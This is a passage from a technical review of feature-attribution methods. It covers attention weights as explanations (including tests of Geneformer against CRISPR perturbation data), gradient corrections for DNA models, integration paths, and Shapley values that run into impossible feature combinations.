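"Not informative" refers to the rest of the input space, so an explanation with that label can still contain information. A gradient, for example, gives the exact slope at x, so it can pass the small-change test of Bilodeau and colleagues and still fail this one. Any reduction in complexity, however slight, is enough for an explanation to count as "informative".

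Günther and colleagues introduce the class F to express prior knowledge about the model rather than the features. Every practical reading of a score relies on some such knowledge, even if it is unstated. A user who takes a positive score to mean "more of this feature raises the output" assumes something like the rule that excluded models B and C. But if the user already knows that the model is linear and knows all its weights, a gradient adds nothing.

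Assumptions that constrain an explanation are justified only if they are true of the model itself. A developer can read the depth of a decision tree directly, or build a network whose output cannot fall as a given input rises. But when a doctor knows that risk increases with the dose of a drug, that is a fact about patients. A model trained on biased records may have learned the opposite, and an explanation that assumes the doctor's rule would hide this.

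## Attention weights compared with known networks

A transformer uses attention weights to compute its prediction, whereas analysts calculate integrated gradients and Shapley values from a model's outputs. Some biologists treat attention weights as a map of which inputs influence which and compare it with known gene networks. The comparison explains predictions only if the weights reflect what the output depends on and learning the known relations lowers the training loss, and neither is guaranteed.

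### From an attention weight to the output

Several steps lie between an attention weight and the output. For example, a position might attend to two others, A and B, with every value vector simplified to a single number.

1. The weights multiply the values. One head gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1. If A's value is 0.1 and B's is −4, A adds 0.09 and B adds −0.4. B has a ninth of A's weight but more than four times its effect, in the opposite direction.
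2. The layer adds up its heads. A second head gives A and B a weight of 0.5 each and has its own values, 0 for A and 0.8 for B. It adds 0.4 from B, which exactly cancels B's effect in the first head.
3. The skip connection adds the position's old content. If that was 5, the position now holds 5.09, and almost none of it came through attention in this layer.
4. A feed-forward layer transforms the result. Suppose the output depends only on a unit that computes max(0, h − 6), where h is the position's content. Even if each head put all its weight on its larger value, h would reach only 5 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 5.9. The unit therefore returns 0 whatever the attention weights are.

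Different weights can also produce exactly the same mixture. If three positions have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) all give 2. For a head with 2,000 positions and value vectors of 64 numbers, a change in the weights must satisfy 64 linear equations to keep the mixture the same and one more to keep the sum of the weights at 1. The weights can therefore change in at least 1,935 independent directions without changing the mixture.

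*Order in the Court* (2021) lists two corrections from 2020. Kobayashi and colleagues take the size of the transformed value vectors into account, which deals with the first step. Brunner and colleagues remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the mixture. Neither accounts for what later layers do with the mixture.

### Why the weights need not follow known relations

Training changes a transformer's queries, keys and values to reduce its prediction error. The standard objective doesn't measure whether the attention weights match a grammar book or a gene database, so two sets of attention weights that lead to the same predictions score equally well.

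Models of single cells typically learn by predicting hidden parts of a cell's gene activity from the rest. Any gene whose activity varies with gene B's can help predict B. It could be a gene that regulates B, one that B regulates, one with the same regulator as B, or one that is active in the same type of cell. All four can receive a large attention weight, but only the first regulates B. An attention head's weights also have to add up to 1, so the head must assign weight to some of its inputs even when no gene is useful.

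Attention weights can match known relations when those relations help with prediction. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes two examples from language models. Vig and Belinkov found that attention aligns with grammatical dependencies, most strongly in the middle layers. Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that follow particular syntactic relations, along with heads that attend to a fixed offset, such as the previous word. A match shows only that the relation is visible in a head's weights, and the prediction may not depend on that head.

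### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights show why a text classifier made its prediction. They reasoned that, if so, different weights should lead to different predictions. But randomly shuffling the weights often changed the output very little. They could even construct weights that highlighted entirely different words, for example in a negative film review, and gave effectively the same prediction. Simple models that encode each word separately did better on these tests, which makes sense because each position in such a model holds only its own word.

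Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights of a finished model, which doesn't show that a model could have learned those weights in training, so Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to find adversarial weights. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), these weights performed less reliably than those learned normally. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. The two results are compatible, since learned weights can contain useful information even if other weights would give the same output.

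Later work has not settled the general dispute. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested. The 2026 paper also notes that most earlier studies tested classifiers rather than models that generate text.

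A large attention weight does not reliably mean that a word matters to the prediction. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that Serrano and Smith also found this in 2019 with a different set of tests. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) adds that a faithful score must give the direction of a feature's effect, which unsigned attention weights can't do. Earlier tests had not checked for direction.

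Attention weights that look right to people can also be wrong about which words influence the model. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) compared a model whose attention received its own training with one whose attention did not. In about 700 ratings, people judged the attention sensible 93.3% of the time with this training and 87.9% without it. But checking words in order of their trained weight took 17 attempts on average to find the most influential word, more than checking them in random order.

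Applied biologists have largely been cautious about interpreting attention weights. Sardar, Dash and colleagues (2026) review AI for drug-resistant infections in *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*. They describe a consensus that attention weights indicate a model's focus rather than the causal importance of a feature. They recommend checking attention against integrated gradients, which is useful even though integrated gradients have the problems described in the previous section.

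### A test against gene regulation

scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on the gene activity of millions of single cells. Each position stands for a gene, so the weight between two positions looks like a link in a gene network, and the developers of both models present the reconstruction of such networks as a key application. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this use with 37 analyses.

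The main test uses CRISPR interference, a technique that reduces the activity of one chosen gene. The dataset covers more than 640,000 cells of K562, a leukaemia cell line. For each of 280 genes targeted in the experiments, Kendiukhov scored every other gene by its link to that gene and checked whether the genes whose activity changed had higher scores.

The measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen gene that changed has a higher score than a randomly chosen gene that did not. If the changed genes score 5 and 2 and the unchanged ones 3 and 1, the changed gene scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

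Geneformer was trained on 30 million cells. Its attention weights reached 0.704 in layer 13, which Kendiukhov had picked in advance using separate brain data. Correlation between the two genes' activity, which can be computed from a single dataset, did about as well, at 0.703.

Three properties of the scored gene alone did much better: its average activity, its variance across cells, and its dropout rate (the share of cells in which the gene was not detected). Variance alone reached 0.881, even though a gene's variance is the same whichever gene the experimenters turned down and so contains no information about which gene regulates which. Some genes probably respond to many different disturbances, or vary so much that a change is easy to detect.

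| Score used to rank the genes | AUROC in K562 cells | AUROC in RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Dropout rate | 0.81 | 0.797 |
| Average activity | 0.84 | 0.851 |
| Variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene properties | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The figures for single gene properties in K562 come from a smaller set of 151 experiments, but variance also reached 0.887 in a set of 269.

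Attention could still be useful if it contained information that the gene properties lack. To check, Kendiukhov fitted a logistic regression to 559,720 pairs of genes and tested it on experiments left out of the fitting. The three gene properties together gave an AUROC of 0.895, and adding the attention weights lowered it by 0.0004. With this many pairs, the test would almost certainly have detected a gain of 0.005. Results were similar with decision trees, and when the genes being scored were also left out of the fitting.

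### Removing attention heads

Kendiukhov also tested whether particular heads matter. Geneformer has 324 heads, 18 in each of its 18 layers. Kendiukhov ranked them by how well their weights match TRRUST, a database of known links between transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) and the genes they control. Removing the 5, 10, 20 or 50 best-matching heads did not significantly lower the AUROC, which was still 0.701 with all 50 removed. Removing 20 random heads caused a small but statistically significant drop, to 0.697.

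Kendiukhov concludes that the heads matching known regulation matter less than random ones. The evidence is weak, because removing 50 random heads did no significant harm either. The drop after removing 20 random heads may depend on which heads were sampled.

The AUROC in this experiment also measures how well attention weights rank genes, not how well Geneformer predicts. The baseline of 0.704 is the figure for layer 13. If Kendiukhov kept reading the weights from that layer, changes to later layers could not have affected the result. That would explain why removing all the heads in layer 14 left the AUROC exactly the same. Some of the heads that best match TRRUST are probably in these late layers too.

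The matching heads do affect the model's output. Kendiukhov found that replacing the weights in ten of them with equal weights changed the output 23 times as much as doing the same to ten random heads. The comparison with gene properties is therefore better evidence against attention than the removal of heads.

Kendiukhov also used the value vectors, scoring each pair of genes by the similarity of the value-vector mixtures they receive. The best AUROC for this score was 0.587, against 0.706 for plain correlation. But two genes can receive similar mixtures without drawing on each other, so this result is weak evidence about corrections that multiply each weight by the size of its value vector.

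### Evidence in favour of attention

Geneformer's attention contains biological structure that differs by layer. Attention weights match known physical interactions between proteins best in the first layer, with an AUROC of 0.640, and the match declines in deeper layers. The match with TRRUST grows with depth and peaks at 0.750 in layer 15, compared with 0.649 for correlation. The weights barely predict whether genes share a Reactome pathway, with an AUROC of 0.523 or less in every layer.

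Whether attention's match with TRRUST reflects regulation depends on what one controls for. Controlling for the correlation between the two genes leaves 97% of the association, so attention doesn't just reproduce correlation. But when Kendiukhov removed the part of the layer 13 weights that general statistics of gene activity can explain, the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about 76% of the signal above chance. Correlation lost only about 9% with the same adjustment. A score can do well against TRRUST by being high for every pair that includes a prominent gene, even if it doesn't distinguish that gene's real targets from other genes.

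Attention's advantage over correlation is larger and more robust in RPE1 cells, which come from the retina. Across more than 1,100 experiments, attention scored about 0.75 and correlation 0.66. The advantage persisted when Kendiukhov restricted the analysis to the 2,000 most variable genes, as in K562. But variance alone scored 0.866 in these cells, and adding attention to the gene properties raised the AUROC by only 0.0001. Attention seems to be a better proxy for the gene properties than correlation is. The advantage reversed in 77 K562 experiments that increased gene activity instead of reducing it, where attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65.

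Kendiukhov also proposes a remedy for datasets that mix different kinds of cells. If gene A regulates gene B in only 100 of 1,000 cells, a correlation of 0.6 in those cells shrinks to roughly 0.06 across all 1,000. The remedy is to group cells with similar states, score each pair of genes within every group, and keep, for example, the highest score. Kendiukhov reports that this improves the recovery of known links by up to 1.85 times.

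The 1.85-fold gain is not good evidence for attention. The main text attributes it to brain data, but the detailed results show it in simulated data, where the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.486 to 0.900. The methods section also describes the scores within each group as correlations. With real attention weights from 497 brain cells, AUROC rose by at most 0.060 in any layer and did not improve in layer 13, the best layer.

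### Effects of a perturbation and direct regulation

Turning a gene down does not reveal its direct targets. If gene A activates B and B activates C, turning down A also changes C, although A does not regulate C directly. B itself may not change if another gene compensates for the loss of A. A perfect map of direct regulation would therefore get some perturbation effects wrong, and gene variance can predict many effects without any map. The near-zero gain from adding attention shows that the weights don't help to predict which genes respond, but they could still contain information about direct regulation.

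TRRUST is closer to that second question, but it covers only a fraction of the real links. High AUROCs against it can also mislead. In kidney cells, scGPT's attention reached an AUROC of 0.934, but only 51 of about 3.7 million possible links were in the database. Lists of the top-ranked links contained almost none of those 51, with F1 scores around 0.0001, which matters because a biologist choosing links for a laboratory experiment needs the top of the list to be right.

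In one comparison, on brain tissue, methods designed to reconstruct gene networks performed about as well as attention. The AUROC was 0.523 for GENIE3, 0.526 for GRNBoost2 and 0.524 for attention. Either all three fail, or the database is a poor reference for this tissue. Kendiukhov acknowledges that no method is known to recover causal regulation at this scale, so the tests had no positive control to show that they could detect it. Geneformer may also store information about regulation outside its attention weights, for example in its feed-forward layers.

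### Explaining a prediction with part of a knowledge graph

Another approach is to start from known relations and let the model select which ones to use. *Interpretable High-order Knowledge Graph Neural Network for Predicting Synthetic Lethality* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies this to pairs of genes in cancer. Two genes are synthetic lethal if a cell survives losing either one but dies if it loses both. A drug that blocks one can kill tumour cells that have already lost the other.

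Their model, DGIB4SL, uses a knowledge graph with 54,012 nodes, such as genes, pathways and diseases, and about 2.2 million labelled edges between them. For each pair of genes, it takes the part of the graph that lies close to both and learns a probability for every edge in it. During training, it includes or drops each edge at random according to these probabilities and makes its prediction from the remaining subgraph. The objective for a subgraph G̃ of the neighbourhood G is to minimise

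−I(Y; G̃) + β · I(G; G̃)

where Y says whether the pair is synthetic lethal, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The first term rewards subgraphs that predict the answer, and the second penalises them for keeping more of the neighbourhood than necessary. A further term makes the subgraphs differ from each other, because a pair of genes can be synthetic lethal for several reasons. By default, the model returns three subgraphs per pair.

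In principle, this solves one of the problems with attention, because edges outside the subgraph pass on no information, whereas an edge with a small attention weight still passes on some. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because Chen, Cai and colleagues adapt their edge-scoring formula from a graph attention network, and the trained model keeps every edge that scores above the median, about half of them.

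The DGIB4SL paper criticises attention for favouring frequent edges in the graph and for changing from one training run to the next. Its main evidence is a comparison of DGIB4SL with four earlier models that explain their predictions with attention or similar learned weights. One measure is infidelity, the error in using the explanation scores to predict how the output changes when the input is disturbed. It was 6,200 for DGIB4SL and between 58,000 and 1.8 million for the others. DGIB4SL's explanations were also more concentrated on a few edges and more varied.

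Each method explains a different model, so these numbers do not show that subgraphs explain a model better than attention. Infidelity also depends on the scale of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten can change it greatly without changing which edges rank highest. If the outputs are probabilities, they can change by at most 1, so errors in the thousands mainly reflect the scale of the scores.

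A fairer comparison would change only how the model selects edges. Chen, Cai and colleagues built a version of DGIB4SL with attention in place of the subgraph objective, and it predicted about as accurately as the original. But they report only its accuracy, not the infidelity of its explanations. Their evidence on stability is also limited to one pair of genes, three training runs and a comparison with one attention-based model.

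The dataset has no known correct explanations, so the paper also interprets an example, the genes BRCA1 and E2F1. One subgraph suggests that the cell can no longer repair broken DNA, and the other that it gets stuck while copying its DNA. Both mechanisms are plausible, but some of the edge labels make no sense. For example, an edge from BRCA1 to another gene has a label that the paper defines as "Pharmacological class includes compound", although neither gene is a drug or a class of drugs. The biological interpretation therefore comes largely from what the researchers already know about the genes.

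Because every edge comes from a graph of recorded relations, the explanation will tend to look familiar to a biologist even if the model selected the wrong edges. A better test would be to delete the selected edges and check whether this changes the prediction more than deleting the same number of other edges does.

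## Gradients when only some inputs are possible

A gradient describes how a model's output responds to every small change in the input, including changes that cannot happen. Training data determine a model's behaviour only where there are data. Suppose two columns of a table always hold the same temperature, and the target is that temperature. The models x1, x2 and 5x1 − 4x2 all fit perfectly, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4). In real data the two columns can only change together, and a one-degree rise in both raises every model's output by one degree. The gradients differ only because the models give different outputs for rows with two different temperatures, and no such rows exist.

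Gradient descent does not shrink the unsupported part of the gradient in a linear model trained on these data. Every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. If the random starting weights are 0.9 and −0.5, training ends at 1.2 and −0.2. The second column gets a negative gradient only because of the random start.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. Let the inputs have d dimensions, and let all the training data lie in a flat subspace through the origin, which leaves ℓ directions at right angles to it. The weights in those ℓ directions keep their random starting values. With high probability, the part of the gradient at right angles to the data has a length of at least

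√( kℓ / 2md )

where k of the m hidden units are active. If half the units are active and half the directions contain no data, this is about 0.35, however long training lasts. Smaller starting weights reduce it, and so does L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights that shrinks the untrained ones at every step.

### The correction for DNA

Models that take DNA sequences as input usually encode the letter at each position (A, C, G or T) in four indicator columns, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0). The four numbers always sum to 1, so they lie on a flat surface in four-dimensional space. The network can accept any four numbers, but all its training data lie on this surface.

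Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove the part of the gradient that points off the surface. The direction at right angles to it is n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), which has length 1. The part of a gradient G along n is (G · n)n. Since G · n is half the sum of the four entries, each entry of (G · n)n is a quarter of the sum, which is the mean μ. So

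G_corrected = G − (G · n)n = G − (μ, μ, μ, μ)

The whole correction is to subtract the mean at each position, which takes one line of code.

For example, the gradient (5, 3, 4, 4) has a mean of 4, so the corrected gradient is (1, −1, 0, 0). The removed part, (4, 4, 4, 4), has length 8, and the original gradient has length √66 ≈ 8.12. The sine of the angle between the original gradient and the surface is therefore 8/8.12 ≈ 0.985, so the angle is about 80 degrees. If the letter at this position is A, a map of the raw gradient shows a score of 5, which makes the position look important, but the corrected score is 1.

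The correction does not change the estimated effect of a mutation. To a first approximation, replacing A with C changes the output by C's entry minus A's, which is 3 − 5 = −2 before the correction and −1 − 1 = −2 after it. The noise is a problem for people who read one letter's entry by itself, which most attribution maps encourage.

### How much it helps

To test the correction against a known answer, Majdandzic and colleagues generated 20,000 sequences of 200 letters and inserted motifs, short patterns that particular proteins bind to. Sequences in the positive class contained three to five motifs from a small core set, and the other sequences contained motifs from a larger background set. The researchers trained four types of convolutional network, 50 times each with different random starting weights, and compared the attribution maps with the true motif positions. The correction consistently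 improved the maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over several baselines.

In each map, the gradient was more than 60 degrees off the surface at about 5–15% of positions, more than 45 degrees off at 10–20% and more than 30 degrees off at 20–40%. Majdandzic and colleagues still conclude that the learned functions largely align with the surface. This seems too generous, because gradients pointing in random directions in four dimensions would exceed these angles at about 6%, 18% and 39% of positions, close to what they observed. Many of the large angles, though, occur at positions with low scores, where the correction makes little visible difference.

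Real sequences have no known answers, so for ten datasets on protein binding the reference was the average map of 50 slightly different models. The correction again helped more where the angles were large. This is good evidence that the correction removes noise that varies from model to model, but the average can still contain errors shared by all 50 models. The example maps for several published models are weaker evidence, because Majdandzic and colleagues picked sequences with large angles and convincing improvements.

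They also found that larger random starting weights increased the off-surface gradients. This fits the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, although the theorem does not strictly apply because the DNA surface does not pass through the origin.

### What the correction leaves in

Majdandzic and colleagues say their correction is no "magic bullet". It uses only one piece of prior knowledge, that four numbers sum to 1, and applies it to each position separately. It does not use information about which letters form a motif, or which motif causes a protein to bind. If a second motif often appears next to the one that matters, and the model has learned to rely on it, the correction does not remove the second motif's score.

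Even the corrected gradient measures how the output changes as the input moves towards sequences that do not exist. Real DNA lies only at the four corners of the surface, and a small step from A towards C leads to something like 99% A and 1% C. If the output along this edge is t², where t is the share of C, the gradient at A is 0, but a full mutation from A to C raises the output by 1.

Biologists can avoid both problems by running the model on mutated sequences, a method called in silico mutagenesis. They replace one letter at a time with each of the three alternatives and record how the output changes. Every input is a valid DNA sequence, so the model's behaviour off the surface has no effect. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* describes this as the gold standard for scoring mutations by computer. The method takes three model runs per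 letter, or 600 for a sequence of 200 letters, whereas a gradient needs only one backward pass. It can also miss redundant motifs, because if a sequence contains two copies of a motif and either is enough, mutating one letter in one copy doesn't change the output.

### Do gradients explain better along the data surface?

Images obey no rule as simple as the one for DNA, but most combinations of pixel values look like static. Researchers commonly assume that natural images lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, called the data manifold. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose that gradient-based scores are more structured and explanatory the more they lie along this surface. They measure this by the fraction

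‖part of E along the surface‖ / ‖E‖

where E is the vector of scores. For the DNA gradient (5, 3, 4, 4), the fraction is √2/√66 ≈ 0.17.

Nobody knows the surface for real photographs, so Bordt and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and rebuilds them, and used it to generate handwritten digits. Each digit has 1,024 pixels but comes from 10 numbers, so they could calculate the surface exactly. A random vector would have a fraction of about √(10/1024) ≈ 0.1. Plain gradients averaged 0.31 and gradient times input averaged 0.40. On all six of their image datasets, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and gradient times input lay closer to the surface than plain gradients did.

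Participants then compared maps without being told what the maps were. In 300 comparisons on small colour photographs, they said gradient times input highlighted the object better 217 times and chose the plain gradient 36 times. But a map that highlights the object is wrong if the model used the background. Gradient times input also multiplies the gradient by the picture itself, which helps the object's outline show through.

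Bordt and colleagues also removed the top-ranked pixels and retrained the classifier to measure how much accuracy it lost. On the digits, ranking pixels by how closely they align with the surface beat every explanation method, even though this ranking does not use the classifier. A ranking can evidently do well on this test by reflecting the data, whether or not it describes the model. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that a random vector along the surface looks structured but is unrelated to the model, so they consider alignment necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

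Even "necessary" is too strong when the classes lie on separate surfaces. In the earlier example of a blood test and a noise sensor, healthy patients lie on the line x1 − x2 = −1 and ill patients on the line x1 − x2 = 1. The perfect model x1 − x2 has the gradient (1, −1), which is at right angles to the direction of both lines, (1, 1), so its fraction is 0. Projecting this gradient onto the data would reduce it to zero, although the data determine how the output changes between the two lines. The DNA correction does not have this problem, because all sequences lie on the same flat surface whatever their class.

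Bordt and colleagues prove a related result, that high accuracy does not guarantee that a network's gradients lie along the surface. They construct a task on which a network classifies every test case correctly, while almost half of its gradients lie along the surface and almost half lie at right angles to it. They read this result as a warning about training.

Adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered to fool it, raised the fraction on the digits from 0.31 to 0.68. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains this increase by proving that, for very small random noise, a gradient lies along the surface exactly to the extent that the model is insensitive to noise pointing off it. The paper also argues that the surface of all natural images is the wrong target because it includes changes to irrelevant backgrounds. The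 gradients of an ideal classifier lie along only the part of the surface that carries information about the class.

In experiments, making training more robust first made gradients look more like the structure of real images, then less like it as accuracy fell. Such training doesn't help explain an existing model, because it produces a different model.

### Integration paths through impossible inputs

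The path used by integrated gradients can pass through impossible inputs even when both of its ends are real. For DNA, Majdandzic and colleagues used the common baseline of all zeros, which is not itself a sequence. The path from this baseline to the letter A passes through (0.5, 0, 0, 0), whose entries sum to 0.5. Only the last point on the path is on the surface where the entries sum to 1.

Starting from a real sequence is better. Halfway between C and A, the input is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which still sums to 1. The entries of the total change sum to 0, so adding the same number to all four gradient entries no longer affects the position's total score. But no training sequence contained half an A. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over several baselines on the line between the original baseline and the input. This reduces noise but cannot avoid impossible inputs, because the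 method still uses points on that line.

The route matters only if features interact. In the earlier example f = x1·x2, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gave each feature 1/2. If x2 can be present only when x1 is, the input (0, 1) is impossible, and a step-by-step route has to go through (1, 0). The first step leaves the output at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1. In a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's gradient depends only on its own value, so every route gives the same scores.

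### A route through real people

A genetic variant comes in 0, 1 or 2 copies, and many models look up a learned vector for each of these values. There is no vector for 0.5 copies, so the usual path is defined only in the space of learned vectors. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, build a path in that space through the genotypes of real people. They link each person in the training data to those with the most similar genotypes, find the shortest chain from a healthy person to the patient, and integrate the gradient along each link. Completeness still holds because the changes in output along the chain add up to the total change.

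They tested this on a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants, using data on 217 people. The gradient's variance from step to step was 0.09 along the chain and 0.87 along the straight line. The variant rankings from the two paths had a correlation of only 0.41. To see which ranking was better, they reset the top-ranked variants to their reference values and measured how fast the prediction fell. They also planted 30 causal variants in simulated data based on real human genomes and checked how well each method recovered them, on a scale where 0.018 is chance and 1 is perfect.

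| Method | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | Recovery, interacting effects, 200 people | Recovery, interacting effects, 2,000 people | Recovery, additive effects, 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, straight line | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Changing one variant at a time | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Kernel SHAP, filling in from real people | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
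| Path through real people | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The chain clearly beats the straight line when effects interact and performs about the same when they are additive, as the theory predicts. Averaging straight-line paths that start from many real people gave a deletion score of 0.45, so the choice of baseline does not explain the whole gain. But Kernel SHAP did about as well as the chain on the real data once it filled in missing variants from real people. With 200 people, close to the size of the real dataset, all methods recovered the planted variants poorly, and Niwarthana and colleagues treat their own ranking of individual variants as weak evidence.

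It is also unclear how often the method finds a chain, because Niwarthana and colleagues do not report this. Everyone on the chain must match the two people at its ends wherever those two match each other. The ends differ at 612 variants on average, which leaves more than 1,000 that must match. Yet even a person's nearest neighbour differs from them at 198 variants on average, and the training set has only about 150 people, so few are likely to qualify. If nobody does, the method falls back to a straight line. If that is common, the large differences from integrated gradients are hard to explain.

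### Curved paths for images

For images, several methods use a generative model to keep the path near realistic pictures. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists some that move through the compressed space of an autoencoder and one that follows a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. Sarpong and Commey point out that someone then has to check the generative model's validity too.

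Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, argue that earlier comparisons changed two things at once, because the new methods replaced the straight line with a curve and the black baseline with random noise. To separate the two changes, Kavak and Wachinger kept the endpoints and straightened the curve. They also tried a straight line from fresh random noise, without a generative model. Each comparison covers 48 tests across three image datasets, two classifiers and nine quality measures.

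| Comparison | Straight line better | No clear difference | Curve better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, same endpoints | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Flow model (PixelDiT), same endpoints | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Line from fresh noise against diffusion curve | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Line from fresh noise against flow curve | 23 | 20 | 5 |

Curved paths had no consistent advantage, and the best method overall in this study averaged the results of straight paths from 16 noise images. Almost all the inputs along those straight paths were unrealistic, because a blend of noise and a photograph is not a natural image. Starting from noise does avoid a problem with black baselines, which give no credit to black pixels even when those pixels are important.

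This result is harder to interpret because five of the nine quality measures judge the scores by replacing pixels with the dataset's average colour, which also produces unnatural images. Sarpong and Commey warn that the prediction in such tests may fall because the model performs poorly on strange inputs, not because the removed pixels were important. Kavak and Wachinger also did not test paths through an autoencoder's compressed space. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses such paths and reports clearer maps that are harder to manipulate.

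A path made only of realistic inputs still contains no information about which features cause which, so causal integrated gradients need a causal graph.

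## Shapley values and impossible combinations of features

An integration path between two real inputs can pass through impossible ones. Computing marginal Shapley values also involves impossible inputs, such as floor 12 of the three-storey building, because it mixes values from the instance with values from a reference row. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) calls this splicing.

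*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of a lender that keeps applicants in one table and their transactions in another. To train a model, an analyst merges the tables into one row per applicant, with columns for age, life stage, employment and total transactions. The model rejects applicant 27, who is 35, "middle", self-employed and has a total of 119. Applicant 29 is 63, "older", unemployed and has a total of 114. When Kernel SHAP fixes the age at 35 and takes the other values from applicant 29, it runs the model on a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". In these data, each age belongs to only one life stage, so no such applicant can exist.

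Kernel SHAP ranked life stage first for applicant 27, with a score of 0.23. When Lee and colleagues excluded impossible combinations, that score fell to 0 and age came first. They used every coalition and every reference row in both calculations, so the difference is not due to sampling error.

### Functional dependencies

The link between age and life stage is a functional dependency, a term from database theory. A set of columns A determines a column B, written A → B, if any two rows with the same values in A also have the same value in B. Age → life stage holds, but the reverse does not, because applicants aged 35 and 54 are both "middle". A functional dependency need not be causal, since an applicant number determines the applicant's age without causing it.

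Some dependencies follow from the design of the database, in which each applicant number belongs to one person. Others follow from the query that built the table. If the query adds up transactions by applicant, the applicant number determines the total. Software can also search the table for dependencies by grouping rows that have the same values in A and checking whether B varies within any group.

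Databases contain other kinds of rules too. For example, a rule may allow only three currencies if the region is North America. Another is the earlier rule that the indicator columns of a category cannot contain two 1s.

### A worked example

An example adapted from a test by Lee and colleagues is a model with two features, age and life stage. It returns 1 if the applicant is over 50 and 0 otherwise. Only when the combination of age and life stage is impossible, it adds an error of 10 × 0.6 = 6 if the life stage is "middle" and 10 × 0.9 = 9 if it is "older". No real applicant triggers the error, so ordinary testing would never reveal it.

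The model returns 0 for the instance (35, middle) and 1 for the reference rows (63, older) and (54, middle).

| Features held fixed | Marginal fill-in | Average | Valid completions only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (63, older) → 1, (54, middle) → 1 | 1 | the same | 1 |
| age 35 | (35, older) → 9, (35, middle) → 0 | 4.5 | (35, middle) → 0 | 0 |
| "middle" | (63, middle) → 7, (54, middle) → 1 | 4 | (54, middle) → 1 | 1 |
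| both | (35, middle) → 0 | 0 | the same | 0 |

With marginal fill-in, age changes the average by 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 if it comes first and by 0 − 4 = −4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.25. Life stage changes the average by 3 if it comes first and by −4.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.75. With valid completions only, age changes the average by −1 in either order and life stage changes it by 0, so their Shapley values are −1 and 0.

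Both pairs add up to −1, the output minus the average output, so completeness doesn't reveal the problem. Marginal fill-in gives life stage three times as much credit as age, although for every real applicant the model's output depends on age alone.

### Conditional SHAP

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, split Kernel SHAP into two parts. The first estimates v(S) for each coalition. The second turns these estimates into scores by finding the φ values that minimise

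Σ_S k(S) · ( v(S) − φ₀ − Σ_{j∈S} φⱼ )²

where φ₀ is the average output. The weight k(S) depends only on the size of the coalition. With four features, it is 0.25 for coalitions of one or three features and 0.125 for pairs. If the sum includes every coalition, the result is the exact Shapley values. The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, so for larger models the software samples them.

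Conditional SHAP keeps the second part and changes the first:

1. For each coalition, estimate how the missing features are distributed among cases that share the fixed values.
2. Draw missing values from that distribution and combine them with the fixed ones.
3. Run the model on the results and average the outputs.

The first step is difficult because the true distribution is rarely known. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses a simple approximation. It finds the k training rows closest to the instance on the fixed features and copies the missing values from them. In the worked example, with the age fixed at 35, the nearest row is the 54-year-old, so k = 1 gives the valid input (35, middle). With k = 2, the method also copies from the 63-year-old and again produces the impossible input (35, older). More data helps, but not at the boundaries between age groups. If "older" starts at 60,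 the neighbours of a 59-year-old include people aged 60 and 61, so the method can still produce (59, older).

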